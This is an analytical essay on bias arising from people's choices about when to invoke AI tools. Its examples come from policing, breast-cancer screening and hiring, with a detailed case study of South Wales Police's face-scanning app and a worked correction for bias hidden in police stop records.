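# Bias from the Human Choice of When to Use an AI Tool

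## How the choice to call a tool can create bias

Many AI tools run only when a person decides to run them. A police officer photographs a passer-by and searches for the face in a database. A radiologist opens the AI viewer for one mammogram but not the next. A recruiter puts some applicants through an automated screen and reads the other applications by hand. Invocation, or "calling the tool", means that a person makes an AI tool run on a particular case or show its result. When people call a tool more often for one group than for another, the groups can fare very differently even if the tool has the same error rate for both.

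No established literature uses the term "invocation bias". The evidence comes from statistics, policing research, medical trials and labour economics, which mostly treat the problem as one of who gets into a dataset or past an earlier stage. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (De-Arteaga, Feuerriegel and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) makes the more general point that fairness is a property of decisions, because it concerns the allocation of goods and burdens. Bias can therefore come from the organisation around an algorithm as well as from the algorithm's output.

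### From eligible people to outcomes

A pipeline is the full sequence from the people a tool could affect to what happens to them in the end. It has five steps:

1. Eligible people: everyone on whom the tool could run, such as the pedestrians on a street or the women attending a screening clinic.
2. The call: someone runs the tool on some of them. The call rate is the share of a group's eligible cases on which this happens.
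3. The output: a match, a risk score, a highlighted patch on an image.
4. The human response: staff follow the output or override it.
5. The outcome: an arrest, a biopsy, a job interview, or nothing at all.

Bias can enter when people choose to use a tool, in the tool's output, or in how people respond to that output. If police officers mostly scan the faces of one ethnic group, their choice of whom to scan is biased, however well the software works. If the software mismatches dark-skinned faces more often than light-skinned ones, the model is biased. If officers question a doubtful match for one group but accept it for another, their response is biased.

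Deciding whether to call a tool is easily confused with deciding whether to follow its output, since both involve human discretion. The EU's AI Act covers both decisions. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to decide not to use it in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.

Most research on human discretion concerns whether people follow a tool's advice. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) describe automation bias, where people follow a recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong, and algorithm aversion, where they ignore a tool after seeing it err. They also cite work finding that judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones, which widened the racial gap in incarceration.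 Their own study looked at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers see a risk score from 1 to 20 and decide whether to send a report of maltreatment for investigation. A technical fault had made some scores wrong, and workers were less likely to follow those scores. That is fairly encouraging evidence about step four. But the county's system showed scores only for the 92.5% of reports that had enough information behind them. Workers had no score to follow or override for the remaining 7.5%, so we can't learn from a study of overrides how those families fared.

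### Counting wrongful actions

For a tool that can get an innocent person into trouble, a simple product gives the expected number of wrongful actions per head in a group:

$$W = c \times n \times f \times a$$

Here $c$ is the call rate, $n$ is the share of people the tool is called on who are not targets, $f$ is the false positive rate (how often the tool flags someone who is not a target), and $a$ is the rate at which staff act on a false positive.

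In a hypothetical example, two groups have 100,000 people each, and a face-matching tool has a false match rate of 0.1% for both. Nearly everyone scanned is innocent, so $n$ is close to 1. Officers act on every match, so $a$ is 1.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible people | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Call rate | 4% | 1% |
| People called | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| False match rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
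| Wrongful actions | about 4 | about 1 |

An innocent member of group A is four times as likely to be wrongly stopped or arrested, and the entire difference comes from the choice to call the tool. To cancel it, the tool would need a false match rate of 0.025% for group A, a quarter of its rate for group B. Gaps at different steps also multiply. Suppose officers look harder at matches from group B and dismiss half the false ones, but act on every match from group A. Group A then has 4 wrongful stops or arrests to group B's 0.5, so a fourfold gap in calling the tool and a twofold gap in acting on its false matches produce an eightfold gap in outcomes.

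If officers scan the same person several times, $c$ in the formula has to be calls per person, since the share of people scanned would undercount exposure. The value of $f$ has to be the false positive rate among the people actually scanned, which may differ from the rate in the developer's test.

Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, worked out the same multiplication for hiring. In their toy example, 100 people apply for a job, 90 from a majority group and 10 from a minority, with equal shares of qualified people in each. The company interviews 20 and hires 2. If it interviews qualified minority applicants at three times the majority rate and then hires evenly, it can expect to hire 1.5 majority candidates and 0.5 minority ones. Giving the preference at the hiring stage instead has the same result. If the company gives minority applicants the interview preference but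 then hires minority interviewees at a third of the majority rate, the two effects cancel, and expected hires return to 1.8 and 0.2, the same proportions as the applicant pool.

The multiplication holds only if both stages judge people by the same quality, in this case fitness for the job. An interviewer who judges applicants by how polished their CVs are can treat equally polished CVs equally and still reject good workers who had no help writing theirs. This pattern seems familiar from police procedure.

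An officer who scans everyone who looks nervous may also apply that standard evenly, but nervousness is a poor predictor of who is on a wanted list.

Bower and colleagues add that a later stage cannot always repair an unfair first one. For example, if only one or two minority applicants get interviews, the company can hire no more than that. Similarly, a careful officer can dismiss a false match after a needless scan, but nobody can later act on a finding from a tool that never ran. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, use a stricter standard, which requires similar treatment for similar individuals. They show that two stages that are each fair can still produce arbitrarily large unfairness together, because people drop out along the way and later decisions may depend on who is left.

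### What a model audit measures

A model audit tests the tool alone and compares its error rates between groups on a fixed set of cases. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) presents a widely known toolkit for this. A user uploads the tool's decisions and the true outcomes, and the software computes several measures for each group, including the false positive rate and the false negative rate (the share of true cases that the tool missed). It then divides each rate by that of a reference group. Under the common "80% rule", a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 counts as fair, and in the face-matching example the ratio is exactly 1.

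The toolkit also reports the share of each group that the tool flagged, but it calculates that share only from the cases in the uploaded data. If the log holds only the scans officers made, the denominator leaves out the 96,000 people in group A and the 99,000 in group B whom nobody scanned, so the reported shares don't show the gap.

Careful model audits can test whether a model treats groups differently. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared an AI system with the first human reader across age, deprivation, ethnicity and breast density. It found no notable differences, although some subgroups had too few cancers to support firm conclusions. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents personas from different social groups and compared their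 choices in identical invented scenarios. Both designs isolate the model by holding the cases fixed, which also removes the human choice of cases.

A pipeline audit starts from everyone eligible and counts outcomes at every stage, including cases where nobody called the tool. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited a hiring service run by Barcelona's city council this way, using about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's labour force but did not appear in the data. Comparing error rates could not have revealed this, because the data contained no errors about them. Finding it required a benchmark population to compare call rates against, which here was the local workforce. New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools but, as Galdón-Clavell points out, does not cover the wider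 process in which employers use them.

### When a low call rate is the injustice

Whether a high call rate hurts or helps depends on the tool. Saleiro and colleagues separate punitive interventions, such as housing inspections that end in fines, from assistive ones, such as help for people at risk of homelessness. They advise auditors to worry about false positives in punitive interventions and false negatives in assistive ones. The same distinction applies to calls. A face scan burdens an innocent pedestrian and carries a small chance of something much worse. But an AI reading of a mammogram benefits a woman with an early tumour, so there the group with the low call rate loses out.

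Suppose a cancer detector leads to one extra cancer found per 1,000 mammograms it reads, in every group. If clinicians use it for 60% of women in one group and 30% in another, and each group has 100,000 women, it leads to 60 extra cancers found in the first group and 30 in the second. An audit of the model would again show no difference between the groups.

Many tools bring both benefits and burdens. A cancer detector finds cancers but also sends healthy women back for further tests, and a hotline score can protect a child or bring investigators to a blameless family. An auditor has to count the benefits and burdens separately before deciding which group the gap has hurt.

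### Accuracy on cases that someone chose

Selective calling also causes a measurement problem. The cases where people call the tool are not a random sample, so accuracy measured on them may not hold for other cases. Statisticians call this distortion a selection effect. It arises when people choose which cases are observed in a way that is related to what is being measured.

A tool might have a false positive rate of 1% on clear images and 5% on blurred ones, regardless of group. If staff call it for group A on equal numbers of clear and blurred images, but for group B only on clear ones, the records will show a false positive rate of 3% for group A and 1% for group B, and the tool will look biased against group A. If staff had called it only on clear images for both groups, it would have looked fair and accurate, and nobody would have learned how it performs on blurred images.

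The problem gets worse if developers use such records to make the tool fairer. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, studied predictors adjusted to be equally accurate across groups on data that a biased policy had already filtered. They proved that, under certain conditions, the adjusted predictor is still unfair on the full population to the same groups the policy had wronged. Their case study was New York's stop-and-frisk programme.

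Research on breast screening has measured a selection effect unusually clearly. Ten American practices gave 747,604 women the option to pay for an AI-enhanced reading, and RSNA's *Women Pay for AI to Boost Mammogram Findings* (2024) reports that the cancer detection rate was 43% higher among those who paid. The researchers, who work for the company DeepHealth, credited 21 points to the AI programme and 22 to higher-risk women enrolling more often, so the raw comparison roughly doubled the apparent effect. In a later study of the same programme, covering over 579,000 women, the company provided the AI at no extra charge to avoid this selection. Radiology Business' *RadNet touts results from largest real-world analysis of AI-powered breast cancer screening* reports a gain of 21.6% in that study. This is close to the earlier corrected figure and makes it more believable, though both figures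 come from the business that sells the service.

Missing tool calls do not always bias the results. In a Scottish study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a computer fault kept the images of 4,992 women, 29.1% of the total, from reaching the AI. Human readers had found cancer at almost the same rate in the affected and unaffected groups, 10.2 and 10.3 per 1,000. The fault seems to have affected women more or less at random, but we cannot assume this when a person chooses whether to call the tool.

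### Four forms of the choice

In the simplest form, a person decides case by case whether to use the tool. An officer picks a face to run through it, or a radiologist decides whether to use the AI on a particular woman's images, as in the German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

People can also steer a tool by supplying its inputs, even if the tool runs automatically. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination*, give the example of a nurse who takes a patient's history, with some discretion over what to write down, and a physician who then recommends for or against cancer screening. Even if the physician treats identical files the same way, equally sick patients can get different recommendations because the nurse recorded their answers differently. The same is true if software replaces the physician.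 In Barcelona, analysts choose the filters and keywords that determine which candidates the platform returns, and nobody records who was excluded.

Bohren and colleagues also tested how much such inputs matter. They asked hiring managers to rate CVs with distinctively white or distinctively Black names. When the work experience was the same, the names made little difference. When the CVs with Black names listed the more limited experience that earlier discrimination would have produced, their ratings fell by about 20% of a standard deviation, even though the researchers had told the managers what caused the gap in experience.

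An organisation can make the choice for thousands of cases at once through the tool's settings. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection of breast cancer*, the hospital site raised the threshold for flagging a mammogram before live use, to fit the staff's workload, and the share sent for extra review fell from 11.2% in the extended pilot to 7.4%. Some designers propose withholding AI advice whenever the model is uncertain. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that uncertainty often falls unevenly across groups, so a rule that doesn't refer to race or sex could still give one group less help from the tool.

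Finally, the affected person may opt in, as the women who paid for AI readings did. Over the year, 23% of those offered the service enrolled, according to the RSNA abstract. Their choice depended partly on their risk and, because there was a fee, presumably on their income too.

### When a gap in call rates has a good explanation

Calling a tool selectively is often sensible. A doctor who runs a tool mainly on patients with worrying symptoms will call it more often for groups where those symptoms are more common. Forcing call rates to be equal would waste tests on some patients and deny tests to others who need them. Equal call rates can therefore be unfair if one group needs the tool more.

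*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) explains why it is hard to tell whether a gap between groups comes from bias or from a legitimate reason. An analysis that omits a relevant factor can make a fair decision-maker look biased, while one that adjusts for too much can hide real bias, for example by adjusting for a diploma that the employer had no good reason to require. To address both problems, the paper compares people of similar estimated risk. In 2.2 million New York police stops, officers searched Black and Hispanic people for weapons more often than white people who were estimated to be equally likely to carry one, and the gap was larger than an ordinary regression suggested. Differences in estimated risk did not explain the gap, though this result depends on how well the recorded details capture what officers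 saw.

A gap in call rates therefore needs explaining, but it does not prove bias by itself. British criminal justice policy has a similar rule, which Prison Reform Trust's *Lammy five years on RAG table* (2023) records as "explain or reform". David Lammy's 2017 review of the treatment of ethnic minorities recommended that agencies either explain an apparent disparity with evidence or introduce reforms to address it. Lammy accepted that many causes of over-representation lie outside the justice system, according to the government's announcement, *Lammy publishes historic review* (2017). An agency may well have a good explanation, but the rule requires it to produce the evidence.

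## Police officers choosing whose face to scan

Since December 2024, police officers in South Wales have been able to use a phone app to photograph someone and search for their face in a police database. The police call this operator-initiated facial recognition. Unlike live facial recognition cameras, which check everyone who walks past, the app checks only the person an officer picks.

South Wales Police and Gwent Police, two neighbouring forces, share the app and were the first in the UK to use one. More than 500 of their officers had trained on it by July 2025, according to Nation.Cymru's *Welsh police officers first in UK to use new facial recognition mobile* (2025). In November 2026 it emerged that about a quarter of the people scanned in South Wales were from ethnic minorities, who make up about 7% of the area's residents. This gap in call rates is large, and the forces have published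 enough of their rules to show where it could have come from.

### How a scan works

Gwent Police's *Standard Operating Procedures for the overt use of Operator Initiated Facial Recognition* (2024) allows a scan only if the officer does not know who the person is. The officer also needs at least one "ground" and at least one "reason".

The grounds for scanning someone's face include suspicion that they have committed a crime, are wanted, are breaching bail or a court order, or are missing and at increased risk. Other grounds include an immediate threat to life or risk of serious harm, and a dead body. The reasons for scanning are that the person cannot give their details, refuses to give them, or seems to have given false ones.

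South Wales Police and Gwent Police's *Policy document for the overt use of Operator Initiated Facial Recognition (OIFR)* (2024) sets out the rest of the process:

1. The officer talks to the person and tries to find out who they are by ordinary means.
2. If that fails, the officer opens the app, selects a ground and a reason, describes the circumstances, and enters the person's apparent gender, age and ethnicity.
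3. The officer chooses which pictures to search: custody photographs, missing people or both.
4. The officer photographs the person, ideally from 1.5 to 2 metres away, and crops the picture to the face.
5. The software turns the face into a numerical template and scores its similarity to the pictures in the database. It returns up to six pictures that score above 0.66, or none if no picture does.
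6. The officer compares these with the photograph and records a match or no match.
7. After a match, the officer records the outcome, such as an arrest. The app deletes the photograph.

Officers cannot change the 0.66 threshold. They do not need the person's consent, but they may not use force to get a picture.

### What the officer decides

The officer first decides whom to approach, before opening the app. The rules for the app do not govern this decision. South Wales Police and Gwent Police's *Joint Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) and Information Security Impact Assessment* (2024) states that police powers to stop people are outside its scope.

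The officer then decides whether the person's answers are good enough. Some of the conditions leave little room for judgement. For example, an unconscious person cannot give a name. Deciding whether to suspect false details takes much more judgement, because one officer may believe an unfamiliar name that another would check with the app.

A language barrier can also count as being unable to give details, although officers should first try other options, such as a translation service. In their policy document, the forces acknowledge a possible "imbalance of use" towards people who may not understand an officer's questions, such as foreign nationals. The rules could therefore produce an ethnic gap in who is scanned even if every officer applied them consistently.

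No senior officer has to approve a scan. According to the forces' impact assessment, live cameras need approval before each deployment, but use of the app is "at the discretion of individual officers". Supervisors should review their officers' scans afterwards, at least monthly, and force-level boards should look at the data at least quarterly.

The app's log is unusually good for this purpose. The app records every search in the officer's electronic notebook, in an entry the officer cannot edit or delete. It also logs searches the officer abandons, with a reason, such as the person giving their correct identity after all.

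But the log starts only when an officer opens the app. If someone gives a doubtful answer and the officer doesn't pursue it, the app records nothing. An independent ethics committee reviewed the planned log in December 2023 and could not identify any further data that the forces should record. A pipeline audit would also need a record of encounters that met the conditions for a scan but did not lead to one.

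### The figures for 2025

South Wales Police officers scanned the faces of 257 adults and 14 children in 2025. Two of the children were under ten, and the rules allow scans at that age only in exceptional circumstances. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained the force's figures through a freedom of information request, and the Guardian published them on 15 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) summarises the Guardian's report.

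People from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those scanned, compared with about 7% of the population and 11% of people arrested in the area. Big Brother Watch (2026) describes the same group as "black and Asian people", which is a narrower category, so one of the descriptions is probably imprecise.

To compare call rates, we need to divide each group's share of scans by its share of the benchmark population. For residents, this gives:

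$$\frac{0.24/0.07}{0.76/0.93} \approx 4.2$$

A resident from an ethnic minority was therefore about 4.2 times as likely to be scanned as a white resident. Using the arrest figures instead gives a ratio of about 2.6.

Only 271 people were scanned, so the 24% figure could be somewhat off by chance. If each scan is treated as an independent draw, the 95% interval is about 19% to 29%. The table shows how this range affects the ratios.

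| Benchmark population | Ethnic minority share | Expected among 271 scans | Ratio of call rates | Range from the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 7% | about 19 | 4.2 | 3.1 to 5.4 |
| People arrested | 11% | about 30 | 2.6 | 1.9 to 3.3 |

The actual number was about 65. The interval would be wider if officers often scanned several companions at once, but chance seems unlikely to explain a gap this large.

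More than half of the scans were of people suspected of a crime, unlawfully at large or breaching bail. The next most common reason was a risk that the person would harm themselves or others. About one scan in ten was for a suspected missing person, and officers used the app to identify a dead person about once a fortnight.

When officers recorded a match, they made an arrest in 48% of cases and took no further action in a third. The reported figures do not include the number of matches, but Nation.Cymru reports an earlier count of outcomes from the first 50 searches in South Wales. They led to 10 arrests, 2 reports for summons, 2 identifications for non-criminal matters and 6 cases of no further action. If those 20 cases were all the matches, 60% of the 50 searches identified nobody.

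The Guardian's figures, as Bot Mutiny relays them, do not break down matches by ethnicity either. Such a breakdown would allow a hit-rate test of whether officers scan one group on weaker suspicion than another. The results would need careful interpretation, because a match also depends on who is already in the custody database. If police arrest one group more readily, more of its members will be in the database to match.

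South Wales Police accepted that the figures "raise concerns about disproportionality". It also said that the number of searches was small, that the technology was at an early stage and that each scan depended on the circumstances facing the officer. The small number is a fair reason for caution about the exact ratio, but it doesn't explain the gap. The force promised to keep reviewing its approach with help from outside panels, so under the "explain or reform" standard it has so far promised only to look for an explanation.

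The force had some warning, because Big Brother Watch said in December 2024 that trial data already showed officers scanning ethnic minorities disproportionately. According to The Justice Gap, South Wales Police had earlier used the tool on 35 people, which is too few for a reliable percentage.

The two forces had also listed the issue in their impact assessment, as a risk that the public might "perceive" disproportionate use. They rated this risk as high, then as low after deciding to record each person's ethnicity to monitor the pattern and answer freedom of information requests about it. These records made the 2025 figures available, but recording ethnicity does not in itself change whom officers choose.

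### What each benchmark assumes

Comparing the people scanned with the area's residents assumes that all residents are equally likely to meet an officer in circumstances that justify a scan, which is probably false. Young people spend more time on the street, and patrols concentrate on some neighbourhoods. Cardiff also draws many visitors, who can be scanned but are not counted as residents.

The arrest benchmark deals with some of these problems, since arrests reflect where officers work and whom they meet. But using it assumes that the pattern of arrests is fair. If officers arrest people from ethnic minorities too readily, the 11% is too high, and the ratio of 2.6 understates the problem. The same problem affects any comparison that starts from records of whom the police stopped.

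Arrests also don't measure the need for a scan, because officers usually arrest people whose names they know or can easily learn, while the app is for people whose names they can't establish. If suspects from ethnic minorities more often speak little English, or more often refuse to give a name because they distrust the police, they would make up a larger share of people eligible for a scan than of people arrested. The rules for using the app would then explain some of the gap.

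The best benchmark population would be everyone who met the written conditions for a scan, whether or not an officer opened the app. There is no count of these people, but reviewers might be able to estimate one by watching body-worn video from a random sample of encounters and noting which ones met the conditions.

The scan and population figures also measure ethnicity differently. Officers enter the ethnicity they perceive, while population figures normally rely on how people describe themselves, so some people will fall into different groups in the two sources. This probably can't account for a fourfold gap, but it adds to the uncertainty.

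### Missing, unwell and dead people

Arrests make little sense as a benchmark for scans of people who are lost or unconscious, and even less for scans of people who have died. These scans may also help the person or their family, so a high call rate is not obviously a burden.

To estimate how much this mixture could matter, suppose that 140 of the 271 scans were of suspects, which fits "more than half", and the other 131 were for other purposes. About 65 of the people scanned were from ethnic minorities. If their share of the other scans matched their share of residents, 9 of the 65 would be in that group. The remaining 56 would make up 40% of the suspects whom officers scanned. The ratio compared with arrests would then be about 5.4, roughly double the headline figure.

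The mixture could also hide the opposite pattern. If ethnic minorities made up 11% of scanned suspects, the same as their share of arrests, then about 50 of the other 131 scans (38%) would have been of ethnic minorities. That seems high, though language barriers with people in distress might explain part of it.

South Wales Police could settle this by publishing ethnicity separately for each ground. The app requires officers to enter both, so the force should already have the data.

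### Whether a scan replaces an arrest

The forces argue in their impact assessment that a quick scan can spare someone an arrest. An officer who cannot establish a suspect's name may otherwise arrest the person to find it out, which can mean hours in custody. On this view, some of the scans behind a group's high call rate may have replaced arrests.

Big Brother Watch instead argues that people in Britain generally do not have to identify themselves to the police, and that the app lets officers make an identity check they could not have made before. The officers' own rules support part of this argument. They state that failing to confirm one's identity is not in itself an offence and does not necessarily make someone liable to arrest.

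The disagreement depends on what would have happened without the app. The scan probably reduced the burden on a person who would otherwise have gone to a police station, but it added one for a person who would otherwise have walked away. We cannot tell from the published outcomes which was more common, because the 48% of matches that led to arrest could include people whom officers would have arrested anyway.

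Refusing a scan may not help much either. Gwent Police tells the public that officers who cannot get a photograph will use their other powers, which can include arresting the person to establish a name and address. According to the impact assessment, officers may not arrest someone solely for refusing the scan, but a refusal might support other grounds for thinking an arrest is necessary.

### Tests of the matching software

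Before the pilot, most of the checks on bias concerned the software, partly because of a court case about the live cameras. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, in 2020, the Court of Appeal found that the force had not done enough to check whether its software was biased by race or sex. The court also found that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to deploy the cameras. Laboratory tests can help with bias in the software, but they don't address officers' discretion.

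The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the software and recommended the 0.66 threshold. The forces report that the laboratory found no identifiable bias in any of the demographic groups it tested. The forces also ran more than 200 controlled searches, and whenever the person was in the database, the correct picture ranked first.

These results are good but limited. If a test of 200 searches produces no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, by the standard statistical rule of thumb of dividing 3 by the number of trials. The upper limit for any one ethnic group would be higher, because each group accounts for only some of the searches. The forces also concede that the laboratory could not reproduce everything that varies on a street, such as lighting.

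Results for one system may not carry over to another. The Justice Gap cites a 2019 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which many algorithms were 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify a Black or East Asian face than a white one. According to Bot Mutiny, Britain's police inspectorate warned in November 2026 that an algorithm used for retrospective searches, which compare saved images with a database, wrongly flagged people from ethnic minorities more often.

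If the software were equally accurate for every group, false matches per head would show the same 4.2-fold gap as the scans. How much this matters depends on how many false matches there are. Gwent Police claims that, at its current threshold, the app returns no results for someone who is not in the database. If this is also true when officers use it on the street, wrongful arrests should be rare in every group, and most of the burden will come from the scan itself and from what officers do after a correct match.

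When false matches happen, they can be serious. In February 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury for a burglary in a city he had never visited, after face-matching software confused him with another person of south Asian heritage. That case seems to have involved a retrospective search rather than the phone app.

### The Information Commissioner's audit

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in Britain, audited the two forces and gave them its "high" assurance rating in August 2025. According to the ICO's *South Wales Police and Gwent Police Data protection audit report* (2025), the rating covers two uses of facial recognition, live cameras and retrospective searches. The auditors observed the phone app in use but did not rate it. Because the pilot was new, they offered feedback instead of formal recommendations, and the published report does not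 include that feedback.

The ICO (2025) explained that its audits examine governance and the use of personal information, such as staff training, how long forces keep data, and their impact assessments. A force can do well on all of these points and still have officers who scan one group much more often than another, which is the issue raised by the 2025 figures. The ICO also called the audit a "snapshot in time" and said that it did not amount to approval for other forces.

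The ICO had raised concerns about the app earlier, when the forces consulted it on their plans. It asked what problem the app would solve, whether scans would be strictly necessary, what their legal basis was, and how often the software might miss people. The forces say they revised their assessment to answer these points. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the ICO was urging police to improve data governance as they introduced facial recognition more widely.

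### Fingerprints and number plates

Officers were choosing whom to check against a database well before they could scan faces. Since 2018, British police have used handheld scanners that compare a fingerprint with criminal and immigration records. The Justice Gap reports that Black people were four times as likely as white people to be stopped and scanned, and Asian people twice as likely. These ratios are similar to the one for face scans in South Wales and, like that one, don't account for how many people in each group met the conditions for a check. They are also harder to interpret because the immigration search gives officers a reason to scan people who seem foreign.

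American research on number plate checks had a better benchmark. In *Race and Place* (2002), Albert Meehan and Michael Ponder studied a mostly white suburb near a largely Black city. Officers there could use their patrol car computers to look up a passing driver's number plate before deciding whether to stop the car. The researchers compared the drivers that officers looked up with those that observers counted on the same roads.

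Officers looked up Black drivers disproportionately often, and the gap grew as those drivers went further into white neighbourhoods. Searches there were no more likely to find legal problems, so the drivers' records did not seem to justify the extra attention. The police computers also logged searches that led to no stop, which a study of traffic stops would have missed.

The South Wales log similarly records face scans, but no one has done the equivalent of the roadside count. Meehan and Ponder's result suggests that location would matter here too. A force-wide ratio of 4.2 could combine a small gap in the diverse parts of Cardiff with a much larger gap in places where a person from an ethnic minority stands out.

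### London and the United States

The Metropolitan Police is trying out handheld facial recognition with 100 officers in London, according to Big Brother Watch. The group wants police to halt new deployments until Parliament passes a law on facial recognition.

Comparing London's figures with those from South Wales requires ratios. About 46% of Londoners were from Asian, Black, mixed or other non-white ethnic groups at the 2021 census, so a 46% share of scans would match the resident population. If London's officers showed the same 4.2-fold gap as those in South Wales, the share would be about 78%. A 50% share in London would look far worse than the 24% in South Wales but would represent a much smaller gap.

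US immigration agents have a similar phone app, Mobile Fortify, which they use to photograph people and check their identity and immigration status against government records. Big Brother Watch says agents have used this kind of technology to target ethnic minority communities, but it gives no figures. Testing that claim would require counting how many of the people agents questioned were scanned and how many were not. It would also require examining how agents chose whom to question, since an agent who goes by appearance or accent has already selected people by ethnicity before taking out the phone.

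## What police stop records hide

The log of face scans in South Wales begins when an officer opens the app. Ordinary stop records also leave people out, because police usually write nothing down about those they notice but don't stop. Researchers have long used these records to study whether officers treat people of different races differently after stopping them. But if officers also discriminate in choosing whom to stop, the records can make their treatment of the people they stop look fairer than it is, or even biased in the opposite direction.

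*Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) derives the size of this error and applies the result to about 5 million pedestrian stops in New York.

### A worked example

Suppose police officers encounter 1,000 white people and 1,000 Black people in similar circumstances. An encounter here means only that an officer sees someone.

The officers stop 100 of the white people, all on serious suspicion, and use force against 20 of them. They stop 100 of the Black people on equally serious suspicion and use force against 25. They also stop another 100 Black people over minor matters, such as jaywalking, for which they would not have stopped a white person, and use force against 5 of them.

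| | White people | Black people |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Serious stops | 100 | 100 |
| Force in serious stops | 20 (20%) | 25 (25%) |
| Minor stops | 0 | 100 |
| Force in minor stops | none | 5 (5%) |
| Force per recorded stop | 20% | 15% |
| Force per encounter | 2% | 3% |

Officers use force against Black people more often than against white people in serious stops, and 50% more often per encounter. Yet the stop records show force in 20% of stops of white people and only 15% of stops of Black people, because the minor stops rarely lead to force and lower the average for Black people. An analyst who has only these records may wrongly conclude that officers go easier on Black people.

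If the records marked each stop as serious or minor, the analyst could compare the serious stops separately. Knox and colleagues doubt that real records are good enough for this. An officer's suspicion or sense of threat can affect both whether they stop someone and whether they use force. That state of mind is hard to reconstruct from the officer's report, which the officer may have legal reasons to distort.

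### Four kinds of encounter

Knox and colleagues sort encounters by what the officer would have done if someone of another race had been in the same situation:

- Always-stop: the officer would stop anyone, for example during a violent assault.
- Anti-minority stop: the officer would stop a minority civilian but let a white one pass.
- Anti-white stop: the officer would stop a white civilian but let a minority one pass.
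- Never-stop: the officer would not stop anyone.

Both the minority and white civilians in stop records include people from always-stop encounters, but the minority group also includes people from anti-minority stops, and the white group includes people from any anti-white stops. A comparison of the two groups therefore compares different mixtures of situations. Nobody can sort the individual records into these types, because the type depends on how the officer would have treated a civilian from the other group in the same encounter.

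To work out the error, Knox and colleagues make four assumptions:

1. Every use of force produces a record.
2. Anti-white stops do not happen.
3. Officers use force at least as often in always-stop encounters as they would in encounters that lead to anti-minority stops.
4. Once analysts account for recorded details such as place and time, officers meet minority and white civilians in objectively similar circumstances.

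The last of these is a strong assumption that nobody can test without data on people officers did not stop. Knox and colleagues adopt it, without claiming it is true, to show that the comparison goes wrong even when analysts have all the control variables they could want.

### Correcting the comparison

The correction estimates what would have happened to the stopped minority civilians if they had been white. Some were in always-stop encounters, where officers would still have stopped them but used force at the rate they used it against white people. The others would not have been stopped, so officers would have used no force against them.

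Let $F_m$ and $F_w$ be the rates of force per recorded stop for minority and white civilians, and let $\rho$ be the share of minority stops that officers would not have made if the person were white. The stopped minority civilians would then have faced force at an average rate of $(1-\rho)F_w$. The effect of race on them is:

$$F_m - (1-\rho)F_w = (F_m - F_w) + \rho F_w$$

The first term on the right is the ordinary comparison from stop records, which Knox and colleagues call the naive estimate. It is too low by $\rho F_w$, so it is correct only if officers make no discriminatory stops or never use force against white people.

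In the worked example, the naive estimate is minus 5 percentage points. Half the stops of Black people were discriminatory, and police used force in 20% of stops of white people, so the correction adds 10 points and the true effect is plus 5 points. Across 200 stops, that is 10 extra uses of force, five from harsher treatment in serious stops and five from minor stops that a white person would not have experienced.

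The average effect over everyone stopped, including white people, is harder to calculate because it requires an estimate of how much force officers would have used against the stopped white people if they had been Black. The records show 30 uses of force across 200 stops of Black people, but not how many were in serious stops. Assuming force is at least as common in serious stops as in others, between 15 and 30 of those uses were in serious stops. The average effect then lies between about 1.7 and 6.7 percentage points, and the true figure in the example is 5. Even the lower bound is above zero, although the raw records suggested bias against white people.

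These calculations require $\rho$, and stop records alone are compatible with almost any value of it. But an analyst who wants only the risk per encounter can do without $\rho$ by counting how many people of each group the officers encountered. In the example, officers used force in 30 of 1,000 encounters with one group and 20 of 1,000 with the other, a difference of one percentage point. Knox and colleagues suggest getting such counts for traffic stops from highway cameras, which photograph passing cars whether or not police pull them over.

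### The New York figures

Knox and colleagues reanalysed a 2019 study by the economist Roland Fryer, which used New York police records from 2003 to 2013. Fryer had compared how often officers used force when they stopped people of different races, controlling for details such as the person's behaviour and the precinct.

Correcting the estimates required a value for $\rho$. One earlier study, by Gelman, Fagan and Kiss, implied that differences in past arrest rates could not explain 32% of stops of Black people. Another, by Goel, Rao and Shroff, used hit rates and implied a minimum of 34%. The agreement is encouraging, but both studies used stop records from the same police department.

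The correction made a large difference to the estimated number of times officers treated Black and Hispanic people in ways they would not have treated white people:

| | Naive estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Officers laid hands on someone because of race | 75,000 | 307,000 |
| Officers handcuffed someone because of race | 10,000 | 56,000 |
| Discriminatory share of all uses of force | 10% | 39% |

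The correction grows in proportion to $\rho$. If the true share of discriminatory stops were half the estimate, about 25% of uses of force would be discriminatory instead of 39%. That would still be far above the naive figure.

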